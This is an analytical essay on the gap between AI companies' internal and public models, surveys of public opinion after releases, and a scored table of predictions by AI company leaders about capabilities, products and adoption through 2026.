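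GPT-5 made a worse first impression because ChatGPT's new automatic switch, which chose how to handle each request, stopped working for part of launch day. Sam Altman wrote the next day, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), that the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He also promised to let paying subscribers go back to GPT-4o.

People who followed AI closely had a different reason to be disappointed. They had already seen most of the improvement since GPT-4, one model at a time.

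Most ChatGPT users had not used a reasoning model before GPT-5. According to Altman's figures, quoted in Willison (2025), less than 1% of free users and 7% of subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, were using one on a given day before the launch. Within three days of it, these shares had risen to 7% and 24%. The figures cover daily use, so they don't show how many people had ever tried a reasoning model, though that number must have been higher.

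Subscribers had been able to use OpenAI's reasoning models since September 2024. Eleven months later, 93% of them still did not use one on a typical day. For these people, the delay between a model's public release and their first regular use of it was longer than the release gap of almost any recent model.

Although many users came to GPT-5 straight from GPT-4o, they weren't delighted with it, partly because of the broken switch. Many everyday requests are also too easy to show a difference between the two models. GPT-4o already handles a recipe or a polite email well, so a better reasoner has little room to improve on it. Users who liked GPT-4o's manner also noticed that it was gone.

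Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) found no very large jump that year, and less improvement in programming than its author had expected. But it estimated that METR's time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. By that measure, progress had been somewhat faster than usual, even though the launch that people remembered was a letdown. The post adds that o3 may have caused a one-time rise, with progress returning to its normal rate afterwards.

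### Public models that few people use

The delay between release and use continued after GPT-5. In July 2026, about 6% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying subscribers (more than 50 million of over 900 million), according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had roughly 8 million weekly users, less than 1% of ChatGPT's total, according to company executives' counts reported by The Next Web (2026). Nearly half of American adults used chatbots, but most commonly to look up information.

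Even within one product, people can misjudge which model they are using. Willison (2026) noted in April that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, which reported a knowledge cutoff of April 2024. A user might assume that the voice model is the most advanced and take its mistakes as typical of AI in 2026. In Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, similarly complains that many people let one session with the free version of ChatGPT define their view of AI.

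A July 2026 poll of 1,110 American adults is consistent with this. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reports that 33% thought AI was better than people at questions requiring complex reasoning, and 28% thought it was worse. People who said they used AI a lot were more likely to rate it above humans, but the poll can't show whether they learned this from better models or use AI a lot because they already thought highly of it.

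Releasing internal models sooner would do little to change what people believe about AI progress if they never use the current public model. It would have the most effect on people who follow announcements and want to test the claims in them.

People can also think highly of AI's ability without approving of it. Axios describes a group of "resisters" who understand the technology, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. Polls about whether AI is good for society are therefore a poor measure of whether people know what it can do.

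### Surveys before and after releases

The cases above suggest that release gaps leave outsiders with outdated beliefs, but a few famous cases can't show how large the effect is. Several studies have measured opinion before and after major AI events.

| Study | What it compared | Result or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI, each year | 26% in 2022, 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024, 47% in 2025, 48% in 2026 |
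| *Perceptions of Sentient AI* | 1,232 Americans in late 2021 and a new sample of 1,169 in April and May 2023 | Many events between the two surveys |
| *Last Week with ChatGPT* | Posts on the Chinese site Weibo before and after GPT-4's release | Significantly fewer neutral posts afterwards |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same panel in summer 2025 and spring 2026 | Small rise in expected impact, mostly among experts and skilled forecasters |

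In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026), awareness rose by 7 points a year until 2025 and then almost stopped rising, although Pew also changed the wording of its question in 2026. A yearly survey can't show which release, film or news story made people pay attention. The survey in *Perceptions of Sentient AI* has the same limitation, because the public argument about whether Google's LaMDA was sentient and the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 all happened between its two samples.

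*Last Week with ChatGPT* (2023) looked at a shorter period. After GPT-4 came out, Weibo users wrote more often in clearly positive or negative terms and used the word "safe" more. This is evidence that a release can make opinions more definite, at least among people who post about it. Most of these people follow AI news, and we can't tell from the comparison what they would have thought if OpenAI had released the model six months earlier.

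The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more informative because many of the same people answered twice. They forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of a technology's importance, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts' forecasts rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Forecasts by superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

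Outsiders who answered the same survey had an outdated picture of what AI could already do. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, they predicted the longest task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best published result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median predictions were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of that model since February, so most of the progress that respondents expected by December had happened before any of them answered.

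The panellists could have known that Mythos Preview existed, because Anthropic had announced it on 7 April, but they didn't have METR's measurement. A company can therefore correct some outdated beliefs without releasing a model, by letting evaluators test it and publish the results.

### What forecasters and investors do after a release

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures how the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, changed from 15 days before to 15 days after each of 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

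This is close to an even split. A fair coin would come up heads at least 17 times in 30 tosses about 29% of the time. The releases could still have been impressive, because forecasters already expect progress and a better model should move their date earlier only if it beats expectations. GPT-5's reception fits this pattern, because even a record-breaking model can disappoint people who expected more.

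Andrews and Farboodi also found that interest rates on long-term American government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. The fall was statistically significant over the 30 trading days centred on the release, but over a period twice as long it was not significant after the economists corrected for testing many bonds. Rates began falling before release day, and the economists think this may be because some outsiders had early access. If so, part of the market learned about the models before the public did, but rumours and previews could also explain the early fall.

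The fall in rates is puzzling because an investor who expects AI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, has less reason to save, and both beliefs should push rates up. Andrews and Farboodi consider several explanations, such as AI profits going to wealthy people who save more, but can't choose between them. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) makes the result look less secure. He added more open-weight models, for a total of 47, and found that rates rose by about 0.1 points around open-weight releases. When he pooled open and closed models, the effect was roughly zero.

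None of these studies isolates the effect of the release gap, because they compare the world before and after a release. Isolating it would require knowing what people would have believed if the same model had come out sooner. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closer to an experiment because it surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a single event, but the event was a discussion of AI risk, not a release. According to its introduction, comparatively little research has examined how people change their minds about such risks.

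A better test would randomly assign participants to use either the newest model or last year's for several weeks, then ask both groups what AI can do and check their answers. Until someone does this, the claim that release gaps make the public underestimate AI remains a plausible hypothesis.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models one after another helps society adjust. Its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* states that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". People can experience the benefits and harms while the stakes are low, the economy can adapt, and governments have time to write rules. The company also learns how people misuse its models, which it can't fully predict in a laboratory.

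The policy has exceptions. OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits. In a later safety statement, it mentioned limiting a model to trusted users, or releasing tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. Mills reports that some people in the industry now favour something similar for the most advanced models. The public would then see more of what AI produces but have less opportunity to test the models.

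OpenAI now describes its 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 as excessive caution from a time when it expected AGI to arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputes this in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, saying that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, which was already a gradual approach.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's argument. When GPT-5 made reasoning available by default, the share of free users who used it on a given day rose at least sevenfold within days. Those people experienced for themselves an ability they had previously ignored, which they could not have done by reading a system card.

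But small steps can hide the total change. If each record is only about two points above the last, users may never notice a moment when AI became much better. The Forecasting Research Institute's public panel barely changed its view over nine months of frequent releases, which fits this objection, although its members may have doubted that better models would have much effect on society. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* expects everyday life to feel "surprisingly constant" despite rapid progress. That could mean people are adapting well, but it could also mean governments see no reason to act.

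Gradual release gives people time, but someone still has to point out how far the technology has come. It would help to compare each new model with the one from a year earlier as well as with its immediate predecessor.

Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* raises a different problem with the argument, that it doesn't justify doing research at full speed. If society needs time to adjust to each model, a company should presumably wait before building the next. Frequent releases make the steps smaller but don't slow the overall pace.

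### Could the gap end in a shock?

Gradual release also works only while public models stay close to internal ones. A commenter on the forum post *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* expects AI's usefulness to grow fairly continuously inside the companies but in jumps outside them. If research accelerates and companies release models no more often than before, each release covers more progress.

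Suppose the record on Epoch AI's index rises by 14 points a year and a company releases a model every two months. Each release then adds about 2.3 points. If progress becomes twice as fast, each release adds 4.7 points, about the size of the jump from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. If the company then keeps its models internal for a year at that pace, its next release is 28 points better, which is more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The public would see in one day a change that employees had a year to get used to.

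This arithmetic is not a forecast, because competitors would probably release something in the meantime, and open-weight models have stayed within about a year of the leaders. A company could also warn the public with test results and demonstrations. Perry's reaction to Sora suggests that people can take a preview seriously, but they have good reason not to, given the record of edited videos and missing features.

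Patel counts "waking up the public and governments" among the benefits of requiring companies to release a model before it can help build its successor. This requirement would prevent the largest jumps between public releases. But OpenAI's argument for learning while the stakes are low weakens as the stakes rise, so the approach that worked for ChatGPT may not suit a model that can break into computer systems.

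### Are insiders too enthusiastic?

If insiders think more highly of AI than other people do, they may know something that others don't. But people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to take a job at an AI company, and many employees own shares that rise in value if investors come to expect the same.

In a 2024 survey reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap*, 73% of AI experts, but only 23% of the American public, expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The experts did not necessarily have access to unreleased models, so early access can't explain most of that difference.

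In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked AI company staff, AI policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and the public for detailed forecasts. The median forecast for annual American economic growth around 2030 was between 2.4% and 2.5% in every group. For growth around 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, the AI specialists forecast 5.3% and the economists 3.5%. But forecasts varied more within each group than between groups.

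That is hard to reconcile with the view that insiders as a whole are carried away by enthusiasm or self-interest. But only 27 of the participants worked in the AI industry, and the growth figures combine their answers with those of 25 policy researchers. The sample included people from start-ups, so some of the 27 may never have used an unreleased leading model. Those with the strongest views or the most valuable shares may have been too busy to complete an eight-hour survey.

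People with a financial interest in AI aren't always optimistic about it. The employees who told Mills that unreleased models were too dangerous to release were arguing against sales that would benefit their employers, and they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Advertising is a less plausible motive for anonymous complaints about a company's management than for its press releases, even if "too powerful to release" could be good advertising.

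If insiders have a head start of about two and a half months, as Buck estimated, an employee could be right about whether AI can do a particular task today when an outsider is wrong. But that head start is much too short to explain why one person expects AI to transform the economy within five years and another expects it to take fifty. Insiders' temperament, values and financial interests probably shape their views on such questions more than anything they have seen in private.

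## Have companies' predictions for the next year come true?

AI companies' predictions have come true less often than might be expected given their early access to new models. Of twelve predictions that companies and their leaders made between April 2024 and November 2025, five came true on time, two came true late, and four had not come true by 5 December 2026. The other is too vague to judge. For four of the five that came true on time, the evidence depends on AI companies' own definitions or counts.

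### How to score a prediction

A prediction counts if it fell due at least three months after the speaker made it and no later than the end of the following calendar year. This leaves out short-term predictions, such as OpenAI's May 2024 promise that subscribers would get a new voice mode within weeks. It also leaves out predictions with no clear deadline, such as one from January 2026 by Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. He wrote that most of the industry would match his company's use of AI for coding "in the coming months" (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*).

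The original wording of a prediction matters because retellings change it. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said on 10 March 2025 that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months". He added that in twelve months we "may be" in a world where it writes essentially all of it. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) that week left out the "may", which makes him look rasher than he was. The following January, an article in Fortune (2026) gave the first prediction as "six to nine months" and "up to 90%", which makes him look more accurate.

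The test for a prediction must not change afterwards. A claim applies to everyone unless the speaker limited it to one company. A prediction is on time if the event happened by the last date the speaker gave, and late if it happened after that but before 5 December 2026. If the event had not happened by then, the prediction has not come true. If the wording provides no clear test, the prediction cannot be judged.

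Words such as "may" and "plausible" don't affect how a prediction is marked, but the table includes them because a single miss doesn't show that a company was wrong to say "may". Someone who gives ten events a 50% chance each should expect about five of them not to happen.

The table also separates predictions about abilities, product dates and adoption. A prediction about an ability comes true if just one model has it. A product date depends on the company's own schedule, and adoption depends on many people changing how they work.

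The table includes famous hits and misses, along with less-remembered predictions from the same speeches, essays and earnings calls. It is still not a random sample, because many of these sources were widely reported.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Type | Due | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, "probably next year" | Ability | End of 2025 | Not arrived |
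| Musk, July 2024 | Release of Grok 3 | Product | End of 2024 | Late (February 2025) |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce | Adoption | End of 2025 | On time |
| Altman, January 2025 | Those agents "may" materially change companies' output | Adoption | End of 2025 | Impossible to judge |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), January 2025 | AI that can work as a mid-level engineer | Ability | End of 2025 | Late (about mid-2026) |
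| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | An AI assistant that reaches more than a billion people | Adoption | End of 2025 | On time (May 2025) |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Adoption | September 2025 | Not arrived |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | Adoption | March 2026 | Not arrived |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Anthropic's models "may" reach its safety level ASL-3 | Ability | End of 2025 | On time (May 2025) |
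| Musk, August 2025 | Release of Grok 5 | Product | End of 2025 | Not arrived |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern is "plausible" | Ability | September 2026 | On time, by OpenAI's own measure |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" | Ability | End of 2026 | On time |

Three of the five predictions about ability came true on time, compared with two of the five about adoption and neither of the two about products. Both product predictions were Musk's, so they are better evidence of his record than of the industry's. Other companies often give no release date, or give one only a few weeks ahead.

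Hedged predictions came true on time more often than confident ones. Three of the four with "may" or "plausible" did, compared with two of the seven without, leaving out one that can't be judged. If speakers chose these words carefully, the confident predictions should have done better. But with so few predictions, chance alone would favour the hedged ones at least this much about one time in five.

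### Agents and engineers

Altman wrote in his blog post *Reflections* that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". NDTV quoted the post in *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*

The first half of Altman's prediction came true in software. OpenAI reports that by December 2025 its average engineer was using Codex, the company's coding agent, for most of their work with OpenAI products. Other jobs changed later, even at OpenAI, where legal, finance and recruiting staff made the same switch around April 2026. But Altman predicted only the first agents, and their use by a few thousand programmers is enough to fulfill that prediction.

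The second half of Altman's prediction has no clear test, because he didn't say how large a change would be material or how many companies it had to affect. Whether it came true depends on the company. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer added per day began to rise in 2025, after staying flat for four years. But the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index that October.

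Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as "a sort of midlevel engineer". He repeated the prediction on an earnings call later that month. Anthropic's description of how its own staff progress provides a useful definition of "mid-level". A new engineer might get a specific instruction, such as fixing a broken export button, while a more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and decides how to approach it.

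By that standard, AI was probably not a mid-level engineer at the end of 2025. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it rose 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May 2026, which implies a rate of about 26% in November 2025. Many staff also thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026. These are Anthropic's own figures, and a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, but they show a large change after Zuckerberg's deadline.

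Calling Meta's prediction "late" may be too generous to Meta, since the evidence comes from a competitor's model. Liberty mentions a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, which suggests that Meta still needed Claude despite having its own models.

On the same earnings call, Zuckerberg said he expected an AI assistant to reach more than a billion people in 2025, and he thought it would be Meta's. In May he announced that Meta AI had a billion monthly users. This prediction was easier to meet than his other one because Meta had built the assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, so people who used those apps didn't have to install anything.

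### Safety levels and discoveries

Amodei's third prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations was that Anthropic's models might reach level 3 on the company's AI safety scale (ASL-3) that year. A model at that level could help an unskilled person do things related to chemical, biological or radiological weapons that would otherwise take, for example, a PhD in virology.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards. The prediction was on time, though Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. It had not shown that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

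OpenAI's prediction about discoveries was too cautious. In November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond". Ten months later, it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem by one of its unreleased models, and Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. The first part of the prediction was on time, but the first more significant discovery came at least 15 months early. Neither result is a very small discovery by any reasonable standard, though people can dispute how much help the models had.

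### Musk's dates

In July 2024 Musk said that Grok 3 would come out at the end of the year. It came out on 17 February 2025, 48 days late. In August 2025 he said that Grok 5 would be out by the end of the year, and that November he moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. Grok 5 missed both dates and had still not been released on 10 November 2026, when Musk predicted that it would pass Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, International Business Times UK reported.

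Musk's AGI prediction is harder to score. In an April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human. He said it would arrive within two years, and probably the next year. Both dates have passed.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model likely marked the onset of AGI, according to *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a different test from Musk's. Astra had not clearly passed OpenAI's test, as it scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index.

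High scores on tests with "AGI" in their name don't settle whether the predictions came true either. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model adapts to unfamiliar problems. But OpenAI ran the model with its own surrounding software, and Franzen points out that such software can make a large difference to the score. In August, NVIDIA had reported 100% on the test's public set with a system built around existing models.

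Musk's prediction is rated "not arrived" on the reading that "smarter" covers most kinds of thinking. AI has proved theorems that no mathematician could, so if mathematics were the only test, he might only be late. But AI still falls short of what Epoch AI expects from an ordinary employee, so it is not smarter than the smartest human in the usual sense.

### Does AI write 90% of code?

The deadline for Amodei's 90% prediction fell between 10 June and 10 September 2025. He didn't limit it to Anthropic, and he was answering a question about jobs in general, so most of his audience would have taken him to mean all software. But he later defended it by pointing to his own company, and whether the prediction came true depends on whether it covered all software or only Anthropic's.

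| Which code? | Around the deadline | Later figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lines added to its shared codebase | About 50% in October 2025 | More than 80% in May 2026 | Late at best |
| Anthropic, including scripts and experiments | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025 | 90% or more by June 2026 | Possibly on time |
| Other leading companies | About 30% at Microsoft in April 2025 | No company-wide figure for OpenAI | Impossible to judge overall |
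| All software | 20% to 40% at most businesses, as of January 2026 | No comparable figure | Not arrived |

The October 2025 estimates come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which drew on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. It found that a minority of teams had reached 90%, but the average for code merged into the company's codebase was closer to 50%. The share was higher if the count included any useful code, such as scripts that someone runs once and throws away, but Redwood Research thinks most people would not count those as code an engineer has written.

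Amodei described the result more favourably. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. A few weeks later he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Journalists reported the first answer, and Redwood Research mostly blames Amodei for this because he didn't clearly correct the record.

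Anthropic's later figures show the company moving in the direction he predicted, but more slowly. A spokesperson told Nolan in January 2026 that the company-wide share was between 70% and 90%. That May, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders' figure of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code. It also considers the 80% figure conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people.

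LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (October 2026), an article about Anthropic's share prospectus, reported that Claude writes 90% of Claude's code. If that figure counts only merged code, the prediction came true at Anthropic, at most about a year late. If it also includes scripts, the merged share may still be below 90%.

For other leading companies, there is too little evidence to give one answer. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, and Salesforce gave a similar figure. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon wrote in January 2026 that AI wrote all of his code, but he is only one person and may have adopted the tools earlier than his colleagues. OpenAI's figures on Codex use don't help much, because they measure which product staff use rather than who wrote the code.

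For software as a whole, the prediction did not come true on time. A study in the journal *Science*, which Nolan cites, estimated that AI wrote about 29% of recent functions from the United States in the programming language Python on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a smaller share in other countries. According to Fortune, AI wrote 20% to 40% of the code at most businesses other than Anthropic, up from almost nothing three years earlier.

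The share has probably risen a great deal since January, so figures from then may no longer be a good guide. Anthropic reports that GitHub recorded about one billion commits, or saved changes to code, in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. That rate would produce about 14 billion in a year. If people made no more than one billion of those by hand, the other 93% would come from AI or other automatic tools. This evidence is only suggestive, because a commit can change one line or thousands, and a tool may save its work much more often than a person does.

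Redwood Research treats Amodei's "three to six months" as a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of code within six months. Counting only code at Anthropic, it expected the real wait to be 9 to 15 months. It also estimates that its own more sceptical forecast would have given what actually happened slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei's did, a modest advantage from one prediction. If the claim covers all software, Amodei's error was much larger.

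The percentage is also a weaker measure of productivity than it seems. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that when AI writes nine of every ten lines, engineers would get less than twice as much done, rather than the ten times that the ratio might suggest, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. A commenter on the post argued that if engineers check the code before merging it, the gain should be larger, perhaps fourfold.

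The later evidence falls between the two views. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised output about fourfold, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

### Does OpenAI have an automated research intern?

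OpenAI announced its goal of creating an automated research intern in a livestream in October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman as saying "we think it is plausible" that the company would have such a system by the following September. The Information reported the goal as a more definite prediction by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that systems would be able to do AI research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028.

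"Intern" can mean many things. According to *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, a web article written six months before the deadline, OpenAI promised a system that could run experiments autonomously, analyse data and make small scientific discoveries. This is the article's summary rather than OpenAI's wording, but it shows that at least some people expected a fairly independent system.

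On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people can choose the task, describe it precisely and help along the way. The definition sets no minimum success rate.

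Much of the evidence concerned how much researchers used AI, which can rise even if the results are poor. Some of it was more informative. One of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help had become quieter, and one team had stopped holding troubleshooting office hours because fewer people came. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge past sessions, and by its ratings, agents were succeeding more often at most task lengths.

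The agents still needed a lot of help. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a very small part of what researchers used agents for.

OpenAI published more detailed figures on 18 November in a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results for tasks that agents completed without human help:

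| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones in seven months. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from better ability. OpenAI had also updated its method, so the figures are hard to compare with those in the September report. The results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

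The longest group in the table stops at eight hours, or one working day, while OpenAI's definition refers to a few days. The odds of success fell by about a third between the two groups in October, as task length doubled. As a rough extrapolation, if the odds kept falling at that rate with each doubling, agents would complete about 17% of 24-hour tasks (three working days) without help. Longer tasks could be harder or easier than this suggests.

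A low rate of completing tasks without help doesn't contradict the announcement, because the definition assumes human direction and even a good human intern asks for help. To judge the rate, we would need to know how often human interns complete the same tasks alone. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He is well qualified to compare them, but this was a conference remark rather than a test result.

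Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the assessment. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the assessment is wrong. Kinniment and colleagues at METR, outside OpenAI, support the general trend, as they also found that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly. But they tested public models, so they could not confirm how well OpenAI's internal agents did on OpenAI's own work.

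OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents highly. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher in a survey would have given up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep them. People would hardly make that trade for a tool that only produced more code to review, but the question was hypothetical and the researchers didn't have to give anything up.

On balance, OpenAI met its goal on time under a lenient but reasonable definition. It would probably have missed it under a stricter one, such as completing most three-day tasks without help. The company could have avoided most of the argument by publishing its definition, a set of tasks and a required success rate in October 2025.

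### Does early access make better forecasters?

Early access to a model helps less with predicting the next year than with judging AI today. Buck estimated that working at an AI company gives someone about two and a half months of foresight. For the rest of the year, an insider has to extrapolate from trends, as outsiders do.

The advantage should be greater for a prediction that falls due in three to six months, since the same head start covers two-fifths to four-fifths of the wait. Yet Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code did not come true in that time even at his own company, unless scripts count, though he presumably had access to the relevant data. According to Anthropic, AI's share of the code it merged was in the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. Amodei was predicting a very large change that he had not yet seen, and he was right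 that most of it would happen soon.

In an interview with Patel, Amodei said that progress over the past three years had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he might not have predicted the specific direction that coding took. That margin is small for a forecast about the 2030s, but it makes a prediction about next year almost useless.

OpenAI also underestimated the pace of progress, despite its inside knowledge. In November 2025, it mentioned its own research results as a reason for its forecast, but it expected significant discoveries to take more than a year longer than they did.

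Insiders have a clearer advantage when they can influence the result. OpenAI could direct people and computing power towards an automated intern and decide when it was good enough to announce. Anthropic decides when a model needs ASL-3 safeguards, and Meta could put its assistant in front of billions of people. A company that reaches its own target has shown that it can carry out a plan. That is useful to know, but predicting what AI will do in other workplaces is a different skill.

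Musk ran the company that makes Grok and knew its plans, which should have helped him predict its releases, but both product dates he gave were wrong. Knowing the plans may even have made his predictions less accurate, because a schedule usually shows when work will finish if nothing goes wrong.

### Do fundraising and recruiting bias them?

AI companies gain from making optimistic predictions because investors pay for future growth and many researchers want to work wherever the next advance will happen. The timing of some predictions fits this incentive. Shah (2025), in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*, notes that OpenAI announced its research goals as it completed a restructuring that gave it new ways to raise money.

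According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's prospectus presents "closing the loop", or AI that improves AI, as the core of its business plan. The company also says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Investors therefore have reason to treat its forecasts of self-improving AI as part of the sales pitch, whether or not they are right.

Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic. Six came true late or had not come true, and only OpenAI's forecast about discoveries was clearly too cautious. Bias would produce this pattern, but so would honest enthusiasm, because people who believe AI will advance quickly are more likely to found AI companies, and people in many industries underestimate how long their own projects will take.

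OpenAI's underestimate is some evidence against the view that these forecasts are only advertising, since a company trying to impress investors in November 2025 would have had little reason to predict no significant discoveries until 2028. OpenAI may have wanted to sound responsible, or it may have reported what its researchers thought.

Bold claims don't always help with recruiting, either. Brown made his remark about interns at a conference where young researchers were queueing at OpenAI's booth to meet its staff. Telling them that a model is better than an intern may attract those who want to work with the best AI, but could discourage those hoping for an internship.

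The format of a statement may affect its reliability more than the speaker's motives do. Redwood Research distrusts Amodei's casual remarks, even on simple questions, but accepts precise claims in Anthropic's system cards because more people check them. The 90% claim supports this, since Amodei's answers on stage ranged from 70% to "absolutely true", while Anthropic's later written account gave a lower figure and explained what it counted.

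Bias can also affect how companies report the outcome after the deadline. A company that misses its target may redefine it or stop mentioning it, while one that succeeds will announce it. Redwood Research is more worried about Amodei's reluctance to admit a miss than about his original optimism. It also wants to praise executives for making short-term predictions that people can check, since criticism alone might persuade them to stop.

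### Predictions that are not yet due

These predictions remain undecided. Some have horizons too long for the main table, but they show what the companies have committed themselves to.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Tasks that take a skilled person days "could come into range" | End of 2026 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude writes better code than Anthropic's engineers "within the year" | End of 2026, or June 2027 at the latest |
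| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may handle most or all of software engineering from start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 |
| Musk, November 2026 | Grok 5 passes Claude Opus 5.5 | January to February 2027 |
| Anthropic, by 2025 | Powerful AI exists | Early 2027 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | AI could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
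| Amodei, March 2025 | AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | March 2027 to March 2029 |

Amodei made the prediction about software engineering at Davos in January 2026, and Nolan reports it as a possibility. With about a month left, it looks unlikely to come true in full. In October, OpenAI's agents were completing only about a third of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, and much of an engineer's work takes longer than that.

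Anthropic's prediction about tasks that take days may be impossible to judge, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The company's forecasts of longer tasks also assume that the existing trend will continue, so a slowdown would be evidence against both that assumption and the predicted dates.

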